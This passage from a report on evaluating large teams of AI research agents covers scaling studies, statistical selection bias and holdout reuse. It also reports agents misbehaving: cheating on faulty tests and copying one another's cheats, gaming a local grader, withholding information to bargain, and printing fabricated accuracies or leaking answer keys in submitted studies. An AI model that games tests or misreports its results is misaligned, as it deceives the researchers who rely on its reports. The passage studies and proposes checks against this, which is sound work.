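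Most groups fell somewhat short of doubling their output. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 161 completed assignments to 293, and Claude Sonnet 4 from 132 to 204. DeepSeek-R1 went from 84 to 82, though its results varied widely between runs. OpenAI's o3 slightly more than doubled its output, but it started at only 34, largely because its agents withheld information to bargain with.

Yadav and colleagues describe a much steeper decline in "pipeline efficiency", the share of ready assignments that agents submit. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it falls from 99.8% with ten agents to 73.2% with 20. But for all eight models, the 20-agent figure equals the number of completed assignments divided by 400, the approximate maximum, which is a different quantity from the ten-agent figure. When completed assignments are divided by the maximum at both sizes, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls only from about 80% to 73%.

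The next table sets these studies side by side, together with the software-building experiment by Zhan and colleagues that went up to 1,024 agents.

| Study | Group sizes | What it scored | Who or what judged it | Research tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 1 to 100 | Best solution after 12 hours | Task scorers | Yes, mostly research engineering |
| *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* | 1 to 9 | Share of tasks solved | Checks set by each benchmark | No, apart from some model training |
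| Dochkina | 4 to 256 | Quality of written answers | A language model | No |
| Yadav and colleagues | 10 and 20 | Completed assignments | Rules of the game | No |
| Mieczkowski and colleagues | 1 to 5 | Time to finish, failed tests | A clock and software tests | No |
| Zhan and colleagues | 1 to 1,024 | Share of tests passed | Software tests | No |

### Above 100 agents

None of these studies compares a team of more than 100 agents with the same number of agents working separately on a research task. At exactly 100 agents, the evidence consists of seven scored team runs on four tasks, all using the same model and the same kind of forum.

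*Scaling Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration* describes running a network of more than a thousand agents, in which irregular patterns of connection worked better than regular ones. Wang and colleagues report that the network's performance follows an S-shaped curve that levels off as agents are added. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, the total budget grew with the group, so the experiment can't show whether eight separate groups of 128 agents would have done as well as one group of 1,024.

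The gap is partly due to price. At the $18.16 per agent that Wang and colleagues paid for most tasks, a team of 1,000 would cost about $18,000 for 12 hours, and a fair comparison would need another 1,000 agents in smaller teams. The task also needs enough room for scores to improve. On Graph Node Classification, the formula predicts a score of 90.3 for the best of 1,000 separate agents and 100.3 for the best of 100 teams of ten. The second figure is just above the maximum score, so a single team of 1,000 could at best tie with the teams of ten.

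## Checking that the scores are real

A group of 1,000 agents can submit tens of thousands of candidate solutions in one run, and the experimenter reports the best one. Its score may be too high because the solution was lucky, because the agents learned the test from repeated feedback, or because an agent exploited a flaw in the grading. All three errors tend to grow with the size of the group, so unchecked scores make large groups look better than they are.

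### The luckiest of many candidates

Scores contain noise, since a test set is only a sample of the possible cases and many programs give slightly different results each time they run. Suppose the candidates' true quality has standard deviation *t*, and the noise in each score has standard deviation *s*. If both follow bell curves, the observed scores have standard deviation √(*s*² + *t*²). The best of *N* candidates is on average *a<sub>N</sub>* of these standard deviations above the mean, where *a<sub>N</sub>* is the expected maximum used earlier for best@k. But only a fraction *t*²/(*s*² + *t*²) of that lead is real. The rest is luck, and it overstates the winner's quality by

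$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\,a_N$$

In the photograph example, suppose the development batch has 10,000 photographs. If a model gets 20% of them wrong, its measured error rate has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. If the candidates' true error rates have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, their measured error rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The table shows the winner's lead over the average candidate, in percentage points.

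| Candidates | *a<sub>N</sub>* | Apparent lead | Real lead | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.58 | 1.04 |

Testing more candidates can make a team appear to gain from coordination when it hasn't. If the team tests 1,000 candidates and the separate agents test 100 in total, luck raises the team's best development score by about a quarter of a point more than it raises theirs. That is half of the 0.5-point gain in the photograph example.

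The formula is somewhat pessimistic because it assumes that the candidates' noise is independent. Candidates tested on the same photographs usually get many of the same ones wrong. This shared noise moves all the scores up or down together and has little effect on which candidate wins, so *s* should include only the noise that candidates don't share.

If the experimenter picks the winner by its development score, scoring it on the held-out batch removes the bias, because luck on one batch does not carry over to another. *AIRA_2* reports that Toledo and colleagues found in 2025 that choosing final submissions by their test scores would raise medal rates on MLE-bench by 9 to 13 percentage points. A study that reported each group's best held-out score without disclosing it could show an increase of that size even if the agents' research were no better.

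### When a pass mark is involved

Luck matters even more when a solution has to reach a fixed standard. Suppose a program that recognises handwritten digits needs 99.4% accuracy on 10,000 images. The standard error at that level is √(0.994 × 0.006 / 10,000), about 0.08 percentage points, or eight images. A program with a true accuracy of 99.3% makes 70 mistakes on average, but it has about a one in eight chance of making 60 or fewer and passing. If agents try 20 such programs and the programs' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 93%.

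Agents trying to make the program as small as possible will keep cutting until it barely passes, so the winning program is likely to have passed partly by luck. The compressed digit classifier described earlier passed by a single image, so its true accuracy could easily be a little below 99.4%. Testing it on 10,000 new images would be fair but imprecise. Distinguishing 99.4% from 99.3% with reasonable confidence requires about 40,000 images, which reduce the standard error to 0.04 percentage points.

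### Learning the test from feedback

Picking the luckiest candidate would inflate the score even if each candidate were scored on a new test. Reusing one test biases the score further, because agents use its scores to decide what to try next.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large this bias can get, using simulated data that contained nothing to learn. Each example had 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip, so no method could be right more than half the time. The simulated analyst had 10,000 examples for training and another 10,000 as a holdout set, data kept back for testing. It kept the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined the best 500 into one classifier, and tested the classifier on the same holdout set, where it measured 63% accuracy. The extra 13 points arose because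 each of the 500 variables had been chosen partly for its chance agreement with the holdout labels.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in a loop of 200 rounds. In each round, a small Qwen model proposed up to eight changes to a program that predicts whether a plot of land has a certain type of tree cover. Changes were kept or rejected using a fixed batch of examples. Sun and colleagues used 50,000 other examples to check whether each accepted change was a real improvement. The table gives results for a batch of 2,000 examples, with 30 runs for each rule.

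| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False improvements in 30 runs | Real final gain (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Statistically significant at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Significant, with the 5% divided among all possible comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE, Sun and colleagues' method | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

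With the simplest rule, about 19% of the accepted changes showed no detectable improvement on the 50,000 examples, and with the worst rule in the study, 20.7% showed none. Some of these changes may have been real improvements that were too small to detect. The false improvements did little damage to the final program, which was as good as the one REUSE produced. They matter more to anyone who wants to know what the agents discovered, because about a fifth of the "improvements" on a shared record could be noise.

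REUSE tells the agents only whether it accepted a change, never the score. It also demands stronger evidence as the run goes on, to allow for every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current candidate. If *K* is the number of candidates per round and *p* the number of changes accepted before round *t*, there are

$$\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$$

such sequences. With eight candidates per round and five accepted changes, that is about 80 trillion by round 200. The method therefore misses small improvements late in a run. Suppose the batch has 10,000 examples, the old and new programs disagree on 5% of them, and the experimenter allows a 5% chance of any false improvement in the whole run. By Sun and colleagues' formula, a change has to be worth about 0.85 points for reliable detection in round 1, and about 2.3 points in round 200.

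### Protecting a test from thousands of submissions

Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called the *reusable holdout*, a program that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. For each candidate, it compares the score on the training data with the score on the holdout set. If the two are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout set. If they are far apart, the candidate has probably overfitted, and the program returns the holdout score with random noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops answering.

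In the coin-flip simulation, this prevented the false 63%. It also made reported accuracy less precise, with errors of up to four percentage points, which is far too imprecise to detect a half-point coordination gain.

This scheme can handle thousands of submissions if few of them overfit, because the holdout set only has to grow with the logarithm of their number. Overfitted submissions use up the budget, and a large group can exhaust it quickly. The formal guarantee also requires an impractically large holdout set. For answers accurate to one point over 10,000 submissions, with a budget of 100 and 95% confidence, the proof requires about 20 billion examples. The simulation worked with 10,000 examples, so the proof's requirement is very conservative, but an experimenter with a holdout set of ordinary size has to do without the guarantee.

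*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler protection, a leaderboard that displays a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set step, and rounds the score to that step. Otherwise it keeps displaying the old best. With steps of one percentage point, the displayed score can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive, which limits how much anyone can learn about the test.

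For *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the possible errors grow as follows, leaving out constant factors:

$$\text{ordinary leaderboard: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{Ladder: } \left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error by 10 and the Ladder's by only 1.26. But the Ladder's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of test examples, so halving it takes eight times as many. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) estimates that steps of ten points need about 1,000 examples and steps of one point about a million.

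The Ladder has little effect on the ranking of honest submissions. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on judging photo quality, and the ranking barely changed. The competition had seen little overfitting, so this tested whether the Ladder does harm but not how well it protects against overfitting.

Zheng also found a weakness that matters a great deal for groups of agents. The Ladder tolerates many submissions from one account but not many accounts that share what they learn. With *M* accounts, the limit on the error becomes

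$$\left(\frac{M\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

A team of agents should share a single Ladder. If each of 1,000 agents had its own, the team would amount to one participant with 1,000 accounts, and would need 1,000 times as many test examples for the same guarantee. If every submission came from a new account, the Ladder would give no more protection than an ordinary leaderboard.

Separate agents can safely have one each, since they don't pool their feedback. But a team member would then learn only whether it had beaten the team's best score, while a separate agent would learn of every improvement on its own best, so the two groups would differ in feedback as well as communication. When comparing teams with separate agents, it is simpler to give everyone ordinary development scores and rely on a sealed test that returns nothing during the run.

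### How much agents overfit in practice

These methods guard against the worst case, and ordinary machine-learning research seems far from it. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) report in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that the field had used for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets largely carried over. A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little overfitting.

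Bertran and colleagues tested whether the same is true of AI agents. A single Claude agent worked on each of eight data sets, for up to several hundred iterations, and saw only a score for each attempt. Its scores on the development and held-out data stayed close together throughout. In another set of runs, agents learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best. They did as well as the agents that saw exact scores, or slightly better, on all eight data sets.

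Bertran and colleagues' proposed explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. Most consist of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a training schedule, and a short description cannot include the peculiarities of a particular test set. To check this, they gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method in at most 32 tokens. In 38 of 41 cases, the agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it.

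The results are encouraging, but the remaining errors are large compared with a typical coordination gain. In the runs with yes-or-no feedback, the gap between development and held-out accuracy on the five classification tasks ranged from 0 to 1.9 points. The guaranteed margins of error were 0.6 to 2.5 points, even with a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements. These agents also worked alone, whereas in a team, one agent's overfitted program can become the starting point for everyone else.

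### Overfitting in a team that sees everything

In *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, Bakker (2026) tested how far such a program spreads. In each run, 32 coding agents worked on a hard optimisation problem from ALE-Bench. Bakker changed only which agents could see one another's attempts and scores. Under full visibility, every agent could see all the others, while in the *sparse networks* each could see three or six. Bakker ran each condition three or four times.

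When the agents could all see each other's programs, they copied the best one. Most of them were working on versions of a single program in about half the time this took in a sparse network, although that program scored only slightly better than the others when they adopted it. Progress on the held-out test then levelled off.

Scores on the local grader, which agents could use as they worked, kept rising. Once one agent began gaming the local grader, nearly every other agent quickly copied it. Over 90% of the late gains in local scores disappeared on the held-out test. An experimenter who saw only the local scores would have concluded that the team was still making good progress.

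The sparse networks kept several different programs in use for longer and continued to improve. After the fully visible groups had stalled, the sparse networks gained 5 to 16 times as much on the held-out test. Overfitting spread in only one of 13 sparse runs, but in all four fully visible runs.

That last comparison is convincing even with so few runs. If visibility made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 500 chance that all four fully visible runs would be among the five where overfitting spread. The "5 to 16 times" figure is less informative, because almost any progress looks large compared with a stalled group's gains.

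A sparse network probably helps because it slows copying. When 32 agents can all see one another, a program can reach everyone in one step. If each agent sees three others and is seen by three others, the program needs at least three steps to reach everyone, and agents along the way have time to find something better. Herding was also a problem separate from overfitting, since the fully visible groups still converged early when Bakker prevented overfitting. A smaller set of runs with another model and another problem showed the same pattern.

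Each run used about 32 million output tokens, so testing whether this result holds for other kinds of research will require a large budget. For now, the result is a good reason to include a sparse network in any study of large teams. If a fully visible team of 100 does badly, the cause may be too much visibility rather than too many agents.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can overfit without breaking any rules. Reward hacking is harder to excuse, and agents sometimes put a lot of effort into it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents involved in a security incident that summer seemed motivated mainly by learning how the scorer worked.

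Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads from one agent to another, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong. A correct program failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by breaking an explicit rule. Honest agents could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test, so an agent's submission showed whether it had cheated.

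Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the instructions saying that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record but not the sentence.

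When agents saw a cheat recorded as accepted work, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work.

Models differed a great deal. In the next table, each figure is the share of 78 agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

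Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This may not be true of Anthropic's models in general. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. Adding a line to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated.

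Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When the record contained one cheat and didn't mark work as accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team's chat reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. After the record marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share of cheaters was 12%.

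These rates do not predict how often research teams will cheat. Vaid chose problems on which an honest agent could not pass every test, which made the temptation unusually strong, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Behaviour also depended on the problem. When the 256-agent networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The experiments provide strong evidence that agents copy one another's cheats, but they do not measure how often a first cheat occurs in ordinary research.

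Cheating affects the comparison group too. If 7% of separate agents cheat, the chance that a group of ten includes at least one cheater is 52%, and in a group of 100 it is almost certain. If cheating earns the top score, best@k will be the cheater's score. The experimenter can throw out the few cheating runs and recompute best@k from the others, but in a team, most members may have copied the cheat, possibly leaving little honest work to score.

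Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This is sensible, but every acceptance gives the agents some information about the hidden tests, so those tests can't also provide the final score. A team that records accepted work this way needs three batches of data: one for development scores, one for deciding what to accept, and one for the final score that nobody touches until the end.

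### A checking procedure

The following steps apply equally to the team's result and to the best result from the separate agents. The experimenter should write them down before the run starts.

1. Freeze the solution. When time runs out, pick one solution per group by its development score, and store the exact code, data and settings. Nobody changes anything after this point, even to fix an obvious mistake.
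2. Rerun it on fresh seeds. A *seed* is the number that determines a program's random choices. Run the frozen program with, say, five new seeds and average the results. Leave out the original run, because the agents picked it for its good score.
3. Score it once on a sealed test. If the result is disappointing and the agents go back to work, that test becomes development data and the next attempt needs a new one.
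4. Try it on new tasks. Apply a training method to another data set or a larger model, and an optimisation program to a related problem.
5. Ask a separate party to read and run the code. The readers should not know which group produced it, and they should finish before anyone has seen the sealed score.

No single step is enough. Rerunning the program with fresh seeds reveals a lucky training run but not overfitting, because the program is scored on the same test again, as it was in Agora's reproductions. A sealed test reveals overfitting, but a cheat may still work if the sealed test's scorer has the same flaw as the development scorer. The separate party should therefore write its own scorer from the task description. A referee who sees only a written report can't take any of these steps.

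Testing on new tasks shows how widely a result applies. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) scores research agents selected on one benchmark on four others, including MLE-bench Lite, ALE-Bench and a weather-forecasting benchmark, and gives a standard error for each. A solution that does poorly on new tasks may still be a real success on the original one. For example, a program may pack one set of shapes very well but be useless for other shapes. The experimenter should then claim progress only on the original task.

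Vaid's method for reading the code is a good example to follow. A program flagged suspicious submissions, and language models that weren't told the experimental condition checked every flagged submission and a random 10% of the others. This check was needed because only 78% of the program's flags were correct in the first experiment. After Vaid revised the program, over 99% were correct in the next six experiments.

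A fresh agent can also check a result by trying to reproduce it from a short description, as in Bertran and colleagues' work. They gave agents full access to the development data and told them to maximise their score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the development result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. A fresh agent given a description of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of these 38. It also failed on six of the other 64, so a failure is a reason to look more closely, not proof of cheating. The check is probably less useful for a long, intricate program, which may be impossible to rebuild from even an honest description that short.

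The plan also has to cover what happens when a solution fails. One fair rule is to go back to the group's best earlier version that doesn't depend on the fault and put it through the same steps. The parents recorded in the run's log show which versions depend on the fault.

The size of the sealed test limits how small a gain the final comparison can detect. Suppose the team's model and the best separate agent's model disagree on 5% of 10,000 sealed photographs. The standard error of the difference between their error rates is then about √(0.05 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points, so a gain of 0.5 percentage points is a little over two standard errors. With 40,000 photographs, it would be more than four. A larger test only makes it more certain that this team's model is better than that agent's. Another team might do worse, and estimating how often that happens requires more runs.

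## Judging automated-scientist pipelines and agent communities

Nearly all the groups described so far worked on a question the experimenter chose. In an automated-scientist pipeline, or in a community of agents that publish for one another, agents choose their own questions and write papers about them, so there is no single score. One agent may write about file caching and another about pollutants in drinking water, and no program can rank the two papers. Counting papers doesn't help either, because some pipelines can produce one for about $3.

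### The first pipelines

The AI Scientist, from 2024, starts with a template of working machine-learning code. Language models propose an idea, change the code to test it, run the experiments, write a paper and review it. Its successor, The AI Scientist-v2, needs no template and searches through a tree of possible experiments. The developers submitted three of its papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Fujimura (2026) points out in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* that the developers had "selected the most promising complete output" for submission. The success rate of one in three therefore applies only to selected papers, and the rate for everything the system wrote was probably lower.

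Agent Laboratory, from 2025, imitates a research group. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes how agents acting as doctoral student, postdoc, engineer and professor read the literature, run experiments and write a report. A language model scores the drafts by the criteria of NeurIPS, another leading conference, and the best draft goes forward. Later that year, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (Agents4Science, 2025) announced the first open conference with AI as both main authors and reviewers.

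A reviewer who sees only the text can miss a lot. Fujimura cites a large study in which people rated research ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from experts, but this advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. Luo and colleagues, whom Fujimura also cites, found that logs and code reveal faults such as leaked test data far better than the finished paper does.

Human experts can give such papers very low scores. 科技小蘑菇 (2026), in the Chinese-language article *智能的边界*, describes an experiment in which Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days and about $3,000 of model credit to work on the topics of two conference submissions. The submissions were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Expert reviewers gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had used less than half of their credit. Scores this low would be of little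 use for comparing a team with separate agents, since both could easily get a 1.

### Open methods with a fixed target

Experimenters can restore an objective score by letting agents choose their method but fixing the measure it has to improve. Schmidgall and Moor did this with AgentRxiv, a preprint server where copies of Agent Laboratory upload their papers and search for earlier ones. They told each laboratory to find prompting techniques that would raise GPT-4o mini's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The agents themselves ran on o3-mini. GPT-4o mini solves 70.2% of the problems without help, and readers can compare the techniques in different papers by the accuracy each one achieves.

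| Set-up | Papers | Earlier agent papers available | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, no access to earlier papers | 40 | None | 73.4–73.8% |
| One laboratory | 40 | Its own | 78.2% |
| Three more runs of one laboratory | 40 each | Its own | 77.4% on average |
| Three laboratories in parallel | 120 | All three laboratories' | 79.8% (average of the three: 78.7%) |

The first two rows have the same number of papers, so extra attempts cannot explain the difference of more than four points. But the laboratory in the second row read its own earlier work, so the comparison shows that an agent does better when it can remember what it has tried. This is a much weaker claim than that agents benefit from one another.

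The parallel laboratories shared papers with one another, but they also wrote three times as many as the single laboratory and cost $280 rather than $92. A fair control would be the best of three laboratories that each read only their own papers. The four single-laboratory runs come close to this, and the best reached at least 78.2%. The gain from coordination is therefore at most 1.6 points, or eight problems out of 500, and it depends on one parallel run.

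Schmidgall and Moor also found that the three parallel laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If the seven papers were counted per laboratory, the three had written about 21 in total, so sharing would have reduced the elapsed time but hardly reduced the work.

Agents measured each technique on the same 500 problems used for the final score, so the test was not held out. At 78% accuracy, a score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If 40 equally good techniques made independent errors, the best would score about four points above the average by chance. The real bias is smaller because the techniques share much of the noise, but it could still account for a lead of 1.6 points.

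The single laboratory's best technique has the model reason along several lines and combines the answers according to the model's confidence. It was properly tested on held-out benchmarks. Without further changes, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 63.1% to 70.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of reasoning questions, and from 74.9% to 81.6% on medical exam questions. On graduate-level science questions, the score rose less, from 36.4% to 38.9%. These results are good evidence that the agents found something that works beyond MATH-500. Part of the improvement may come from the extra computation, since the baseline answers each question only once. The technique also helped other models less. Across five models, average accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 82.3% to 83.3%.

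Schmidgall and Moor report no such test for the best technique from the three sharing laboratories. Comparing the two techniques would require many fresh problems. If they disagree on 10% of problems, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 percentage points with 500 problems and 0.5 with 4,000.

Every number in AgentRxiv also needed a human check, because some papers contained results from experiments that had never worked. When code crashed, the repair mechanism sometimes replaced the central part of the method with a placeholder. Some programs printed realistic-looking accuracies generated from random numbers. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the scoring of drafts encouraged this, since the grading model probably gave higher scores to papers that reported better results.

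### Findings withheld from the agents

Another way to create a held-out measure is to hide a discovery and see whether agents make it again. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents the research questions and experimental materials from three papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR, but withheld the findings and web access. The questions were whether a network that plays a box-pushing game forms plans, whether a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure, and how a type of network represents time.

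Before any run, Du and Chung divided the papers' findings into 33 claims. One is that the game-playing network extends its plans forward from the boxes and backward from their targets. A claim counts as recovered only if the agents' final report states it and gives evidence for it.

The agents worked in Station, a simulated research community with six members from three model families. Each agent spends its first 20 rounds alone, then gains access to an archive of papers, a forum and private mail. Agents in such communities tend to drop hard questions for easier ones, so Du and Chung added two mechanisms. A Supervisor agent makes the others keep to the directions they chose for at least 60 rounds, but may not suggest directions itself. Every 50 rounds, each agent must also assess its own work as an outside expert would. At the end, another agent merges all the findings into one report.

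The table gives the percentage of claims recovered, averaged over three runs.

| System | Planning | Output structure | Time | Average | Output tokens on planning (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station, 300 rounds | 75.8 | 70.4 | 41.9 | 62.7 | 7.5–9.0 |
| Station, first 100 rounds | 72.4 | 70.4 | 40.7 | 61.2 | 3.2–3.5 |
| Station without the two mechanisms | 57.9 | | | | |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 3.3–4.3 |
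| AI Scientist-v2 with Gemini | 18.2 | 32.4 | 11.1 | 20.6 | 5.3–5.9 |

Codex Multiagent-v2 is an orchestrated team from OpenAI. Gemini was the best of three models that Du and Chung tried in AI Scientist-v2. They gave both rival systems at least as much experiment time as Station used on average. On the planning task, Station had written no more tokens after 100 rounds than the rivals did. A larger budget therefore doesn't explain Station's lead.

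It is much less clear that interaction does. Station also differs from its rivals in its mix of models, its roles, its reflection prompts and its final merging step, and Du and Chung decline to credit the gain to its decentralised organisation. Merging alone could have a large effect. Suppose each of six separate agents has a 15% chance of establishing any given claim, independently of the others. A report that combines their work would contain

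$$1 - (1 - 0.15)^6 \approx 62\%$$

of the claims, even though no agent had learned anything from another. Real claims differ in difficulty, so separate agents would probably find many of the same ones and the true figure would be lower. Still, the calculation shows why Station needs a control in which six agents have the same models and prompts but no archive, forum or mail, and the last agent merges their six records.

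The grading looks sound, at least for one task. An author of the planning paper graded six reports without knowing which system had written them, and agreed with the automatic grader on 64 of 66 judgments. Contamination is harder to rule out, because the planning paper appeared in April 2025 and the newest model's training data runs to January 2026. Du and Chung argue that agents could not score by memory alone, since a claim needs experimental support, and that the models did not produce most of the findings when asked directly. Chung is a co-author of the planning paper, so for that task one of Station's designers knew well what a successful investigation looked like.

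A score based on recovering known findings gives agents no credit for new ones. One of the planning paper's authors rated the 24 research proposals from Station that did not overlap with the paper's findings and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The ratings suggest little of value went uncounted, though another expert might have disagreed.

Du and Chung also ran two tasks with no paper to rediscover. In one, agents reduced visual mistakes in a model that answers questions about images by halving some of the signals in its last two layers. On the 40 examples the agents had, the model's correct answers rose from 28 to 35. On 1,000 new examples, its accuracy rose only from 88.4% to 89.2%, although another model's rose from 58.5% to 71.2%.

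In the other task, agents studied how one model can pass a trait, such as a liking for cats, to another through unrelated training data. They found that the effect was strongest when the trainable part of the model was medium-sized, and human researchers independently reported the same pattern. A later study by Feng found that the pattern disappears with a better-tuned learning rate and enough data. Agreement between agents and people is therefore weak evidence if both used the same flawed setup.

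### Open problems that a program can check

Unsolved mathematical problems can be scored without a hidden answer when a program can check any proposed solution. EinsteinArena is a platform where agents work on such problems, each with a checking program, a public leaderboard and a discussion forum. By May 2026, agents there had found 12 solutions better than any previously known.

One of these concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 12 in three dimensions. In 11 dimensions, the best arrangement known had 593 spheres, and the agents found one with 604. If *x<sub>i</sub>* is a vector of length 1 pointing from the centre towards sphere *i*, the arrangement is valid when

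$$x_i \cdot x_j \le \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every pair } i \ne j$$

With 604 spheres there are 182,106 pairs to check, which takes a computer very little time.

This result came out of a series of submissions in which agents discussed the problem and borrowed one another's ideas. The record is good evidence that interaction contributed to this discovery. It doesn't show that the same agents would have found less on their own, because no control group worked on the problem without access to the forum and the other agents' solutions. The count of 12 successes also omits the number of attempts. And because the platform supplies the problems, it doesn't test whether agents can choose good ones.

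### A community of 936 agents

The largest experiment on agents that choose their own questions had no common target. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and 41 co-authors published it as *A Society of AI Scientists* on 19 November 2026, according to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*. The community grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35, and its 936 agents wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks.

In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), each laboratory's human operators chose the hardware, budget and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents published on a shared preprint server and exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Most of the studies trained or examined language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so other agents could check the results by running code.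 A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

Of the first laboratory's 62 agents, 20 posted corrections to their own claims before they published the study, making 32 corrections in total. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis, and once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited both equally often. Agents reproduced every headline finding they recomputed from the saved files.

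That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because recomputing a number from saved files shows only that the agent copied or calculated it correctly. In one case, agents exceeded a limit on how often they could call a model, received thousands of error messages, and plotted them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Anyone who recomputed the plot from the saved data would have got the same curve.

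The agents also often misinterpreted null results. Of 552 abstracts that reported one, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect, even though a real effect can easily fail to reach significance in a small sample.

### Reviewers who run the code

In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. At that price, the reviewers mostly read the text without running anything. In a test on 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions, the text-only reviewers found the flaw in 11 of the flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected ones, because the corrected versions openly mentioned the limitation. An objection was therefore almost no evidence that a draft was still flawed.

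Reading the code worked much better. When the reviewers stopped during an outage, the agent editing the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, one gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and one replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy dropped from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

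A guest editor then turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The reviewers were thus fairly good at suggesting what to test, and their major criticisms were about two and a half times as likely as their minor ones to overturn the conclusion. But an editor could tell which major criticisms would do so only by running the tests.

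Similar models also share blind spots, so adding reviewers from the same family may not help much. All 21 text-only judge set-ups failed a basic check that compared real text with text with scrambled word order.

These findings are a problem for plans to let agents distribute research budgets. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes that independent reviewers divide a limited compute budget among competing proposals before the work begins. The reviewers would have only text to go by, since there would be no results to run a script on. A cautious version could allocate compute for a small pilot experiment first and have reviewers run its code before they allocate the rest.

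### How new was the work?

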